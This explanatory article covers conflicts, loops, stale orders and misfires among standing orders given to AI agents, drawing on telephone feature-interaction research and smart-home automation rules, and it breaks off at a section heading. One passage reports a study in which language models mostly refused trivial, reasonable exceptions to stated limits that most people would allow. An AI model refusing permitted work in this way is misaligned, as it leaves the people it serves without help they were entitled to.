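# Conflicts and misfires among standing orders given to AI agents

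## What is a standing order, and how can it go wrong?

A standing order is an instruction that a person gives an AI agent once, in ordinary language, to follow whenever it applies. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can write and also take actions such as sending email, moving files, booking travel or paying bills. "Pay any supplier invoice under $500 when it arrives" is a standing order, but "Pay this invoice" is not, because the instruction is complete once the agent has paid.

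Such orders have multiplied quickly at the AI company Anthropic. Illingworth (2026), in *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI*, quotes a report that the company published about its own workforce in October 2026. According to the report, Anthropic had a few hundred written instructions of this kind for its agents in July 2025 and 8,500 by July 2026. Staff at an AI company presumably use agents more than most people do, and the quoted figure doesn't show how many of the 8,500 still apply. But it would be hard to keep a collection of that size consistent by memory. Ten orders make 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 8,500 make about 36 million, though most of those pairs will never apply to the same agent.

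### The parts of an order

A complete order has six parts. The *trigger* is the event or time at which the agent should act, and the *condition* is something else that must be true at that moment. The *action* is what the agent then does. The *scope* is the range of situations the person meant the order to cover, which is often narrower than its wording. The *approval* requirement specifies whether the agent may act alone or must ask first, and the *lifetime* is how long the order stays in force.

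Few people write down all six. The invoice order has a trigger (an invoice arrives), a condition (it comes from a supplier and is under $500) and an action (pay). It leaves open whether to pay for goods that never arrived, whether anyone should approve the payment, and when the order expires.

A good deal of trouble comes from confusing triggers with conditions. A trigger is an event that happens at a moment, such as an email arriving, while a condition is a state that lasts, such as the date being after the 25th. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, pointed out that earlier work on trigger-action rules, the if-then rules of home and web automation platforms, had neglected the difference between events and states. Home Assistant, a home automation platform, builds its rules on this difference. According to its *Automation triggers*,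 a trigger for an opening door reacts when the door goes from closed to open and does not react again while the door stays open. According to its *Automation conditions*, a condition checks what is true at that moment and never starts anything itself. If the state changes after the check, Home Assistant does not check again.

For example, a rule might pay invoices when they arrive, provided the date is before the 25th. An invoice that arrives at 23:59 on the 24th passes the check, but the money may leave on the 25th. An invoice that arrives on the 27th fails the check. The rule would allow payment again on the 1st, but it runs only when an invoice arrives, so this one stays unpaid until a person finds it.

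Everyday wording can hide whether a condition refers to an instant or a stretch of time. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023), in *Language and Temporal Aspects*, asked 11 Italian speakers with no programming experience to think aloud while choosing the wording of rules for 24 everyday scenarios. "As soon as" conveyed an instant and "while" conveyed a stretch of time, but "if" and "when", the most common choices in such rules, left people unsure which was meant. The study was small, and Andrao and colleagues call the results preliminary, but the same ambiguity occurs in English. For example, "When it is after the 25th, ask me about payments" could mean one question on the 25th or a question before every payment until the month ends.

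### A real example: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people operate mainly through messaging apps. Its documentation page *Standing orders* describes a standing order as a grant of "permanent operating authority" over a defined program of work. Each program specifies its scope, triggers, approval gates (what needs a person's sign-off) and escalation rules (when to stop and ask for help).

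The page's sample order covers a weekly status report. The agent may compile the data, write the report and deliver it every Friday at 4 PM. Standard reports need no approval, but the agent must flag anomalies and escalate if a data source is unavailable or a figure is more than two standard deviations from the norm. The agent may not send the report outside the company, alter the source data, or skip delivery because the numbers look bad.

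The owner writes all this as plain text in a file named AGENTS.md, and OpenClaw inserts that file into the model's context, the text the model works from, at every session. OpenClaw warns owners not to rely on instructions they have given only in conversation. In a long conversation, compaction can drop those instructions when it replaces the agent's working history with a shorter summary.

OpenClaw's *Automation* assigns lasting context and authority to standing orders, and schedules to a separate feature called automations. For example, at 8 AM on a weekday, the scheduler wakes the agent with a message to carry out the inbox triage "per standing orders". The agent reads the order, works through the steps and reports back. The schedule and the order can fail separately. If no job wakes the agent, the order is idle, or as OpenClaw puts it, "standing orders without triggers become suggestions".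 If the owner keeps the order in a subfolder that OpenClaw does not load automatically, and never points to it from AGENTS.md, the agent wakes on time but without its instructions.

OpenClaw's four headings cover most of the six parts, with two gaps. Events and states share one heading, since a trigger can be a "schedule, event, or condition", and lifetime has no heading. The authority lasts until somebody edits the file, and the safeguard is advice to update the orders as needs change and review the agent's logs weekly. One sample order does contain a time limit, but the agent gains freedom when it expires. The owner reviews every social media post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval.

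It is a little odd that a standing order, which gives an agent permission to run a program of work, does not expire by default, because OpenClaw's simple reminders do. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* describes reminders tied to an event, such as a prompt to confirm who owns the rollback whenever someone mentions the launch checklist. Unless the owner changes the defaults, a standing intent expires after 90 days or three firings, whichever comes first, and waits 24 hours between firings.

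### Five orders and their faults

Suppose an office manager gives an agent access to the company's mailbox, chat and payments, and over a few months writes five orders:

1. Pay any supplier invoice under $500 when it arrives.
2. From the 25th of the month, make no payment without asking me.
3. Reply to every supplier email to say it was received.
4. Send travel receipts to Dana for approval.
5. Keep my emails under three sentences.

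Each is sensible alone. Each also leaves something out.

| Order | When it applies | Action | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoices | Event: an invoice arrives. Condition: from a supplier, under $500 | Pay | Duplicates, missing goods |
| 2. Month-end | State: the 25th to the end of the month | Ask before paying | What to do if no answer comes |
| 3. Acknowledgements | Event: a supplier email arrives | Reply | Whether automatic mail counts |
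| 4. Receipts | Event: a travel receipt comes in | Send to Dana | Who approves in Dana's absence |
| 5. Brevity | Whenever the agent writes an email for the manager | Stay under three sentences | Which emails need more |

A supplier's invoice for $300 arrives on the 27th. The invoice order requires the agent to pay on arrival, but the month-end order forbids payment until the manager agrees. This is a *conflict*, meaning that both orders apply and the agent cannot carry out both. The two orders never apply at the same time from the 1st to the 24th, so three weeks without problems are no evidence that they are compatible.

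This conflict may be mild, since most people would treat the month-end order as an exception and ask, which is probably what the manager wants. But neither order refers to the other, and another reader could take invoices under $500 to be the small payments that are not worth a question. Courts have conventions for such cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) lists several. For instance, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and when two provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, neither takes effect. The manager's orders are not ranked, and voiding both would leave the agent with no instruction about the invoice.

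The acknowledgement order can by itself cause a *loop*, a chain of actions that sets off its own first trigger again. The agent replies to a supplier, and the supplier's mail system sends an automatic "thank you for your message". That message is also a supplier email, so the agent replies to it, and the supplier's system answers again. Email engineers encountered this problem long ago. In *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, Moore (2004) wrote that a responder "MUST NOT blindly send a response for every message received", which is roughly what the manager has ordered. Under Moore's standard, automatic messages should carry an Auto-Submitted label in their header, and responders should not answer messages that carry it. For away notices and similar replies, a responder should not send the same sender a repeat response within several days, seven by default. The label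 helps only if the supplier's system adds it. A seven-day limit on the agent's side would stop the loop either way, but a supplier who writes twice in a week would get only one acknowledgement.

Then Dana leaves the company. The receipts order is still clear, but the facts it relies on have changed, which makes it a *stale order*. Receipts go to an inactive mailbox, or to whoever took it over, and the travellers wait for their money. An automatic expiry date only partly solves this. Dana might leave in the second week of a 90-day term, and if Dana stays for years, the expiry stops receipts that somebody should approve.

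The brevity order can go wrong even when every fact behind it still holds. For example, the manager asks for a letter to a customer setting out the terms of a new contract, and the agent sends two sentences. The manager meant the order for routine mail, so the agent has applied it outside its scope. A *misfire* occurs when an agent acts on an order and the person who gave it would not have wanted that. A stale order can also cause a misfire, as when the agent sends a receipt to Dana's old address.

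The opposite fault is a *missed firing*, when the agent fails to act on an order that was due. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists Gmail triggers among the ways to start a job. Suppose a manager attaches the invoice order to one of these, which responds only to email. If a supplier then posts a photo of a $200 invoice in a chat, the payment job doesn't start. The text of the order is in the chat session's context, so the agent may still catch the invoice, but only if it recognises the invoice in the photo and connects it to the order during a conversation about something else. A misfire leaves evidence, such as a wrong payment or a curt letter, but the manager may learn of a missed firing only when the supplier sends a reminder.

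### What ordinary language changes

Programmers' rules can conflict, loop and go stale as well. Ordinary language adds some difficulties of its own, and removes a few.

With a coded rule, software checks for the trigger. An OpenClaw standing intent fires only if every term in at least one of its trigger entries appears in the message, and OpenClaw checks this without calling a model. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes small scripts that watch for a condition, and the job runs only when the script returns the exact value for "fire". With the invoice order, the agent has to judge whether a payment reminder is an invoice, and whether two $300 bills for one delivery count as one $600 bill. Judgment can help. A keyword rule for "invoice" would fire on "thanks for paying the invoice" and miss the photograph, while a capable model may get both right.

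A rule written in code can also fail to do what its author meant. The same OpenClaw page warns about a job meant to run at 9 AM on the 15th, but only if the 15th is a Monday. The obvious way to write this in the scheduler's notation runs the job on every 15th and also on every Monday, so it runs five or six times a month instead of once at most. But the mistake is the same every month, and anyone who knows the notation can find it by reading one line.

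A harder problem is that people leave exceptions unstated because they expect the reader to supply them. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) put six scenarios to 303 people and 13 language models, varying how far each case overstepped a stated rule. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and sets a $10 limit, but the flour costs $10.01; 92.3% of the people would buy it. In another, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived; 72.7% would process the return. The models mostly refused in both cases. People's answers also depended on the size of the breach, while the models refused almost regardless of it. For example, 59.6% of people approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, and 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside.

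The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may make exceptions more readily. It also isn't clear that they always should. A manager may want an agent to refuse to pay $501 under a $500 limit, but be annoyed when the same strictness cuts a contract letter to two sentences. About 8% of the participants would not have bought the flour either. The right exception depends on who gave the order, so the agent has to find out what that person would accept.

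Present evidence suggests that agents seldom try to learn users' standing preferences. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 20 simulated users 284 unspoken standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Agents built on eight models first worked through everyday tasks with each user and could ask anything they liked. They then had to act alone on tasks where a hidden preference decided the right answer. Giving the agents the relevant preference raised their accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points, so the models could mostly apply a preference once they had it. Prompting them to ask about lasting preferences achieved at most 15.5% of that gain.

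Finally, the same text may lead to different behaviour on different days. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates outcome consistency (whether repeated attempts at a task succeed or fail alike) from trajectory consistency (whether the agent takes similar steps each time), and notes that language-model agents vary between runs under identical conditions. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of 50 repeated tasks whose result varied ranged from 18.0% for the steadiest model, GPT-Sol, to 46.0% for Sonnet. The 46% is probably too high as a general rate, because Sonnet varied on only 25.3% of the full set of 87 tasks from which the 50 came. Even in the full set, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time. These results don't measure how often an agent would pay an invoice on Monday and query an identical one on Tuesday,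 but they do make a single successful trial of an order weak evidence that the order works.

Changing the model can also change how an order is read. He and colleagues had five models judge whether replies in thousands of real conversations complied with rules adapted from Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. Those rules were far vaguer than a dollar limit (one required a desire "solely for humanity's benefit"), so models should disagree less about the manager's orders. Telling the models how to read a rule, such as narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement, though the effect varied by rule. The invoice order has no such guidance. If the old model took "supplier" to mean only firms that sell the company goods, and the new one includes the landlord,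 the agent may start paying the $450 parking bill after the switch.

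## What did telephone engineers learn when features interfered with each other?

Telephone companies dealt with conflicts, loops and misfires decades before AI agents existed. In the 1960s computers began to control telephone switches, which let companies add optional functions to the basic service of connecting two people. Engineers call these functions, such as call waiting, call forwarding and voice mail, *features*. When one feature changes how another behaves, they call it *feature interaction*. They have recognised it as an important problem since the early 1980s, according to *About Feature Interaction*, a research guide on the website of Pamela Zave, who worked on the problem at AT&T.

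A telephone feature works much like a standing order. A customer turns it on once, and it then acts whenever its trigger occurs. Developers usually build and test each feature separately, as Calder, Kolberg and colleagues explain in their review *Feature interaction* (2002). So a feature can pass all its own tests and still fail when a customer adds another.

For a while, engineers handled conflicts between features by hand. According to Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, this worked because there were few features and most came from the company that had built the underlying system, so experienced designers could spot clashes before release. Then customers wanted more features, and deregulation let competing firms sell them for the same network. Those firms kept their code private, and an operator might not learn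 that two features interacted until they were already running.

Engineers couldn't forbid all feature interactions, because some are useful. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) describes a customer whose speed-dialling directory lists a friend as "Alice". When Alice rings, the phone should show that name instead of her number. The directory has changed how caller identification behaves, presumably in a way the customer likes.

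### Two cases, step by step

Suppose a customer has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy, and a second call arrives while the customer is talking. Call waiting should sound a tone so that the customer can switch to the new caller, while call forwarding should send the new call to another number. Both features have the same trigger (an incoming call) and the same condition (a busy line), but the network can't do both things with one call. Anyone who compares the descriptions of the two features can find this conflict.

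A harder case involves two customers, A and B. A has a screening feature that blocks outgoing calls to listed numbers, including C's. B forwards calls to C when B's line is busy.

1. A dials B.
2. A's screening feature looks for B's number on the list, does not find it, and lets the call through.
3. B's line is busy, so B's forwarding feature sends the call to C.
4. C answers, and A is talking to someone on A's blocked list.

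Each feature did what its description required. Refusing to forward the call would protect A's list but break B's forwarding. Calder and colleagues note that such cases are very hard to detect because the features can activate at different stages of a call and in different places. A may not know that B forwards calls, and B has no reason to know about A's list.

Whether anything went wrong depends on why A blocked C. If A is a parent who doesn't want a child talking to C, the screening has failed. If A is a firm that blocked C because calls to C are expensive, and B pays for the forwarded part of the call, the firm may not mind.

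Zave lists many more cases. These are some of the simplest:

- Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. Carol's phone rings anyway, because the network does not apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls.
- An office worker's number forwards to a mobility service, which sends each call to wherever the worker is. When the worker is in the office, the service sends the call back to the office number, and the call loops.
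- Bob writes to Alice by email through a service that hides his address. He then turns on an automatic holiday reply, which answers Alice from his real address.

Sometimes a telephone system behaves as designed and still surprises the user. In *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, Bredereke examined a benchmark of 22 examples compiled by practitioners in the telephone industry. Eight of them contained 12 "mode confusions" in all, meaning that the system was in one state while the user believed it was in another. In one example, briefly pressing the phone's hook can either start a three-way call or accept a waiting call. A customer presses it to add a third person just after another call has arrived, but before the call-waiting tone has sounded, and is connected to the new caller instead of getting a dial tone.

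For this example, Bredereke suggests a precedence rule under which the signal accepts a waiting call if there is one. That lets both features work most of the time, but it doesn't remove the surprise, because the customer still hasn't heard the tone. Even when ranking two rules settles what the system does, the person needs to know which rule is in force.

### Three ways to define an interaction

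Engineers who wanted software to find interactions needed an exact definition. Calder and colleagues sort the formal work into three approaches.

In the properties approach, engineers write down what each feature should achieve as statements in logic. They count an interaction when the statements can't all be true together. For the customer with call waiting and forwarding, the statements might be:

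- If a call arrives while the line is busy, the customer's own line receives it.
- If a call arrives while the line is busy, another number receives it.
- Only one line can receive a given call.

These look contradictory, but all three are true if no call ever arrives while the line is busy. The contradiction appears only when engineers add the fact that such calls do arrive. Similarly, the office manager's invoice and month-end orders contradict each other only when someone adds the fact that a small invoice arrives late in the month.

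In the behaviour approach, engineers describe the states each feature can be in and the steps between them, without considering what the feature is for. They then search the combined system for faults that would be bad in almost any system, such as deadlock and non-determinism. In a deadlock, each part waits for another and nothing moves. Non-determinism means that the same event in the same state can have different results, as happens with call waiting and call forwarding if nobody has specified which one acts.

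Endless retrying is another such fault. Zave gives the example of a feature that waits until two phones are free, rings the subscriber and then connects the other person. Alice and Bob both turn it on to reach each other. When both phones become free, the two copies start at about the same time and block each other. Both wait briefly, try again together, and fail again.

Calder and colleagues suggest that this approach may be better at finding unforeseen interactions because its criteria are generic. But it could easily miss the screening case, because A's call reaches C and connects normally, so nothing is stuck or undecided.

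The combined approach handles that case. Write F₁ for A's screening and F₂ for B's forwarding. Let φ₁ be the property "no call that A makes reaches C" and φ₂ the property "calls to B go to C when B is busy". The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ⊕ means "running together with" and ∧ means "and". There is an interaction if

F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ does not satisfy φ₁ ∧ φ₂.

In words, each feature satisfies its own property when it runs alone, but the pair doesn't satisfy both. This is how both features can be correct and the result still wrong. Whether a pair counts as an interaction depends heavily on how engineers word the properties, and the mathematics can't determine which wording matches what A meant. If they write φ₁ as "A cannot dial C's number", the combination satisfies it, and by this definition there is no interaction.

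### Too many combinations, and new features that undo old results

Even with a good definition, checking every combination of features takes a lot of work. Twelve features make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Calder (1998) noted in *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services* that most formal analyses could consider features only in pairs, so they would miss a fault that arises only when three features are combined.

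Checking each pair of features can also take a lot of work, because the number of states multiplies. If one phone and its features can be in 20 states, four phones have 20⁴, or 160,000, joint states. A new feature that doubles the states of each phone raises the total to 2.56 million. Engineers call this *state explosion*. Calder and colleagues found that it affected nearly all the work in the combined approach, and that only a few projects could check every state.

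A common response was *filtering*, in which a quick check discards combinations of features that are unlikely to interfere and leaves the rest for a slower check. Calder and colleagues describe it as the preferred framework in software engineering work on the problem. Many researchers had accepted that automatic tools were suitable only for directing a thorough analysis by people. The danger is that a filter may discard combinations that do interfere, and the slower check is never run on them. For example, a filter that kept only combinations of features belonging to the same customer would keep one customer's call waiting and forwarding, but would miss any conflict between A's screening and B's forwarding.

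Even unlimited computing power would not solve another problem, which is that adding a feature can make a true statement about the existing service false. Basic telephone service gives a busy tone to anyone who calls a busy line, but this is no longer true once the customer adds call forwarding. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never cancels a conclusion that already followed. Calder and colleagues write that new telephone features nearly always require a change to the original service, so adding them is *non-monotonic*.

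Zave shows how adding one feature can change when another acts. Suppose several features can each handle a busy line, and the network picks the one with the highest priority. Feature 1 acts under condition E₁. An engineer then adds feature 2, which has higher priority and acts under condition E₂. Nobody has edited feature 1, but it now acts only under "E₁ and not E₂". In this example the interaction is deliberate and useful, because the engineer didn't have to rewrite feature 1. But any earlier test of feature 1 in which E₂ also held is now out of date.

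Calder and colleagues single out a proposal by Hall that separates a feature's foreground behaviour, roughly what the feature is there to do, from its background behaviour, the ordinary service around it. A new feature often disturbs the background of an old one, and the distinction allowed Hall to rule out many of these clashes as spurious.

The same thing happens with written orders. The office manager's month-end order changes what the invoice order does, though the invoice order's wording stays the same. The invoice order may pass a test in June and still fail after the manager adds the month-end order in July.

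### What the contests found

In a 1998 contest between researchers, six entrants had to use automatic tools to find interactions between pairs of features, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). They had five months to analyse ten features and about two weeks for two more. A committee judged the results against its own list of valid interactions.

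The winning team's tool, Lutess, used random testing, as Du Bousquet (1999) describes in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking Experience Report*. The team simulated a network with four users and wrote down the properties each feature should have. Lutess then generated realistic sequences of actions, such as lifting the handset and dialling, while a separate program checked whether any property was violated. The team tested 78 configurations of one or two features, each on about a million test cases.

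Even Lutess, the best tool in the contest, had plenty of false alarms and gaps when working on a dozen features with formal specifications. It reported 83 interactions, 14 of which were not on the committee's list, and missed 19 of the interactions on the list, more than a fifth of the total.

Du Bousquet attributes both kinds of error mainly to the properties the team had written. For example, the Teen Line feature restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team inferred from the English description that the subscriber should not pay for any calls in those hours without the code. Call forwarding broke that property, because the subscriber paid for the forwarded part of an incoming call. The committee did not count this as an interaction, though a parent who saw the charge on the bill might have.

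The missed interactions often involved things that the descriptions did not state. For example, hanging up ends a call under most features, but not under call waiting, where another caller may still be on hold. The descriptions never defined what it means for a call to end, so the team wrote no property about it for Lutess to check.

The team also learned that giving one feature priority over another can hide faults. In one test, call forwarding diverted A's incoming call to B's phone, but the caller's number appeared on A's silent phone instead. Giving forwarding priority over number display removed the number from A's phone, but B still couldn't see who was calling. Lutess found more interactions when the team gave neither feature priority and combined their outputs, because neither could then mask the other completely. Setting a priority may be a good repair, but it is better to look for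 faults first.

Du Bousquet then tried a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state and can prove that a property always holds. On 12 pairs of features, it found 6 of the 12 interactions that random testing had found. It ran out of time or memory on the four pairs that contained the other 6. The workstation had 128 MB of memory, so a modern computer would get much further, though the number of states would eventually grow too large for it too. The team also "proved" a false property because its model of what users do was too restrictive, a mistake that a bigger computer wouldn't have prevented.

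### Resolving interactions during a call

Engineers can't test a feature against one that doesn't exist yet or that a competitor keeps secret, so some researchers tried to catch interactions during calls. A common design used a *feature manager*, a program that monitors messages between the features and the network and can decide which feature acts.

The simplest feature managers use tables. Engineers record whether each pair of features can work together, and the manager uses the table to allow or block the second feature. This is quick and predictable, but 12 features need 66 entries and 100 features need 4,950, and whoever fills in an entry has to know enough about both features. Another design runs each feature alone in a closed test environment, records its behaviour, and gives the recordings to the manager. This doesn't require access to the source code.

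Marples and Magill found a way to do without advance information. Their manager assumes that an interaction has occurred whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. For the customer with call waiting and forwarding, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A call arrives while the line is busy, and the manager passes the event to the customer's features.
2. Call waiting responds with a tone, and forwarding responds with a new destination. The manager holds both responses back.
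3. Since two features responded, the manager treats this as an interaction.
4. It returns the features to their earlier state, which engineers call *rollback*, and works out the possible outcomes.
5. It chooses one by a fixed order of precedence and lets only that one take effect.

The rule is simple and works with undocumented features. It fits the screening case less well, because A's screening responds when A dials and B's forwarding responds later, when B's line is found busy. Reiff-Marganiec points out that the method assumed a single point of control, which is realistic for an office switchboard but not for a public network. His own version extended it to several control points and replaced the crude precedence scheme. It generates the possible outcomes, removes undesirable ones by general rules, and selects from the rest, for instance by how many features each outcome satisfies.

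Rollback works only if the manager can intercept, delay and block messages, and can restore an earlier state. The features must also have no side effects beyond a few known variables, such as whether a line is busy. A telephone switch can meet these requirements because a held message has not yet affected anybody.

Other researchers replaced the manager's decision with negotiation. A small software agent represents each feature and exchanges proposals and counter-proposals with the other agents. If they can't agree, a negotiator can suggest a compromise or an arbitrator can decide. In one variant, agents score possible goals from 0 to 100, and the system carries out the highest-scoring one. Negotiation is flexible, but designers still have to specify which goals interfere with each other. It also required features to communicate, which was very difficult on the telephone networks of the time.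 Calder and colleagues named only one commercial product that used such a method, Mitel's MediaPath.

Many run-time methods did something much simpler and ended the call. Calder and colleagues ask whether this is so bad. A single call costs very little, and the caller can redial. A clever resolution might take longer to compute and still leave both people confused.

### Fixing the order in advance

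Michael Jackson and Zave designed a network in which features handle a call in a fixed order, rather than waiting for features to conflict. The project's web page, *Distributed Feature Composition*, dates the idea to December 1996.

Under Distributed Feature Composition, each feature is a separate program, and the network links the relevant programs into a chain between the two phones. A program can pass a signal along unchanged, alter it, or stop it. It can work without information about the other features in the chain. Engineers set an order of precedence among the types of feature, and the network follows that order when it builds the chain.

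One of Zave's examples shows why the order matters. Call blocking plays a ringing sound to an unwelcome caller without ringing any phone. Voice mail answers calls that nobody picks up. If voice mail is nearer the caller in the chain, it waits for an answer, gets none, and lets the unwelcome caller leave a message. If call blocking is nearer the caller, it stops the call before voice mail receives it. Engineers can fix the fault by swapping the two programs, without changing either.

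The team used this approach to deliver eleven advanced features in two months for a trial of CallVantage, AT&T's first public internet telephone service, which later served 100,000 customers. AT&T also used the design for its internal teleconferencing. These figures come from the inventors' side and measure use rather than how many bad interactions customers ran into. Still, they are much better evidence of practical value than most of the field could offer.

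A fixed order doesn't help if the right answer depends on something the network can't detect. Zave describes a case in which Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and her secretary, Bob, is working at Carol's desk, a call to Alice should continue to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should ring in Bob's office. The right destination depends on why each person turned on forwarding, but the forwarding settings are the same in both cases.

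### Did the research succeed?

Calder and colleagues write that, on the pessimistic view, the problem is "still unresolved and we have failed thus far". Few working systems used the run-time methods, most case studies involved a very limited set of experiments, and researchers had mostly tested their tools on interactions that were already known. In 1998, Calder had similarly found little evidence that formal methods uncovered unknown interactions.

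A tool that finds a known fault may have succeeded only because its designers knew what to look for. The screening case appears in paper after paper, so any new method can probably handle it. The contests were a fairer test, and Calder and colleagues note that entrants found unexpected interactions. But the 1998 committee scored entrants against a list of interactions it believed existed, so a tool could lose credit for finding a real fault that was not on the list.

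Calder and colleagues consider the pessimistic answer incomplete. They reply that the formal work greatly advanced understanding of the problem, above all by showing that adding features is non-monotonic. Writing formal descriptions also forced engineers to state assumptions they had left vague. Telephone companies rarely discussed their methods, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the research the companies had adopted.

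That reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about understanding and doesn't show that customers met fewer faults. Calder and colleagues speculate that run-time methods remained rare because engineers could still handle, at design time, the problems they encountered, and because changing the network cost too much.

### What carries over to written orders

Most causes of interference had little to do with telephones. Zave lists eight common ones, including exceptions to general rules, people with conflicting goals, and situations with several possible responses. Newer internet-based networks could relieve only one, the use of one signal to mean several things. The others can arise wherever people add instructions separately. The office manager's orders, for example, already contain an exception to a general rule.

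Telephone engineers didn't always have the advantage of precise specifications. The contest team had to interpret English descriptions, as AI agents do, and many of its errors began there. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), an essay on machine-learned components, notes that software engineers have long coped with weak and wrong specifications. It argues that machine learning may make the problem worse, but that the problem isn't fundamentally new.

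The screening case applies to agents almost unchanged. Suppose one employee tells an agent never to send salary data to a contractor, and a colleague has set up an order to forward all payroll questions to that contractor during holidays. Neither person's list contradicts itself, so to find the conflict, someone has to read both lists together and trace an email through both steps.

Marples and Magill's rule is harder to apply to written orders. In the contest's model, a telephone user could do only four things: lift the handset, hang up, dial, or press the hook briefly. The network could always detect which of these had happened and which features responded. An agent has to judge whether a photograph in a chat is an invoice before it can notice that two orders apply to it. If it fails to connect the month-end order with the payment, only one order is triggered, and a check that looks for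 two misses the conflict.

A language model can use information about purpose that a telephone switch could not. If Alice writes "forward my calls to Bob's office, I'm working there this week", a capable agent could work out that her calls should not go on to Bob's secretary. This works only if Alice gives the reason, because "forward my calls to Bob" gives the agent no more information about her purpose than the network had.

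An agent can roll back only some of its actions. It can discard a draft email or an unsubmitted payment, but it usually can't recall a sent email, and getting money back may depend on the supplier. So any comparison between competing orders has to happen while the actions are still proposals. This requirement also shapes present-day run-time checks.

An AI agent has no fallback as harmless as ending a call. If it drops a payment task whenever two orders clash, the supplier goes unpaid. If it stops after paying but before recording the payment, a later run might pay again. Stopping before the payment to ask the manager is closer to what the telephone engineers did, but the payment will be late unless the manager answers before the invoice is due.

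## How do sensible automation rules combine into behaviour nobody asked for?

Telephone companies employed engineers to look for interference between features. In home and web automation, an ordinary user usually assembles the rules and may add them over several years and from several sources.

IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", is a web platform that connects household devices and online services. Each of its rules, called an *applet*, has one trigger and one or more actions, such as turning on the hall light when the user's phone arrives home. An applet may also contain *filter code*, a short script that acts as a condition because it can skip an action, for example at night. SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform, packages its rules in small programs called apps.

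### How one rule disturbs another

*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) represents a rule as R = (T, C, A), where T is the trigger, C the condition and A the action. When two rules run in the same home, the action of R₁ can interfere with the action, trigger or condition of R₂.

Two rules may give one device opposite commands if they share a trigger and their conditions can hold together. Chi and colleagues wrote two SmartThings apps for one motorised window, both triggered by switching on the television. One opens the window if the temperature is above 30°C, and the other closes it if it is raining. On a hot, wet day both run. In tests, the window's switch sometimes only turned on, sometimes only turned off, and sometimes did both, in either order. In other weather the apps don't clash, so the fault can stay hidden for a long time.

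Two rules can conflict even when they have different triggers. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Wang, Datta and colleagues describe one rule that unlocks a door when a sensor detects motion and another that locks it every day at 11 PM. These clash only if something moves at 11. Conflicting rules may even control different devices, as when one turns on a heater and the other opens a window because the room is dark.

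*A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes a milder clash, which it calls a "weak conflict", between two apps that control the same light. An energy-saving app turns the light off after two minutes without movement, and a security app switches it on and off every half hour to make an empty home look occupied. Both apps keep running, but the home looks empty again two minutes after the light comes on. The survey also lists several names that researchers use for directly opposite commands, including "action interference", "feature conflict" and "actuator conflict", so two papers may use different names for the same fault.

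One rule's action can also set off another rule's trigger, which Chi and colleagues write as A₁ ↦ T₂. Users often want this, since linking rules into chains is much of what makes the platforms useful. But a chain can also do something that nobody planned. Chi and colleagues found one in three apps from the public SmartThings collection:

1. CurlingIron turns on a set of power outlets when a sensor detects motion.
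2. SwitchChangesMode changes the home's mode, such as "home" or "away", when a switch turns on.
3. MakeItSo restores the settings saved for that mode, including the door locks.

If the user has set them up to share a switch and a mode, movement in front of a sensor can unlock a door.

Sometimes the chain undoes its first step. A rule turns on the air conditioner, the extra power use pushes the electricity meter over a limit, and an energy-saving rule turns the air conditioner off again. Similarly, in another pair of SmartThings apps, one locks the door when the owner leaves and the other toggles the lock when the owner taps a phone button. An owner who leaves and then taps the button to make sure the door is locked will unlock it.

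Two rules can form a loop if each one's action triggers the other. Wang and colleagues found an applet that phones the user whenever a new appointment appears in the calendar, and another that adds an appointment whenever the user misses a call. A user who misses one call gets a new appointment, which causes another call. The longest loop that Wang and colleagues found had nine rules, in a collection of 30.

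A rule's condition can fail without any visible sign. In one of Chi and colleagues' examples, a burglar-detection rule works only if a floor lamp is on. Another rule turns the lamp off when the home enters sleep mode, so the burglar-detection rule cannot fire that night. The owner may not find out until after a break-in.

A rule can also bypass another rule's condition. Suppose one rule opens the window above 30°C only if the owner is at home and the time is between 8 AM and 6 PM, and a second rule opens it above 30°C with no other condition. The window now opens whenever the temperature is above 30°C, so the first rule's restrictions have no effect. The same could happen to the office manager's $500 limit if a later order told the agent to pay the printer's invoices on arrival without stating a limit.

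Finally, two rules may carry out the same action. Turning off a light twice is harmless, but Wang and colleagues point out that repeating a payment or a dose of medicine could cause harm.

When a user installs an app, Chi and colleagues' tool, HomeGuard, lists the possible interactions and lets the user keep the app, change its settings or remove it. HomeGuard leaves users to judge which interactions are faults, because some want what others would dislike. It also records the pairs the user has accepted, so that it can later search for longer chains that pass through them.

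### Rules that meet through the physical world

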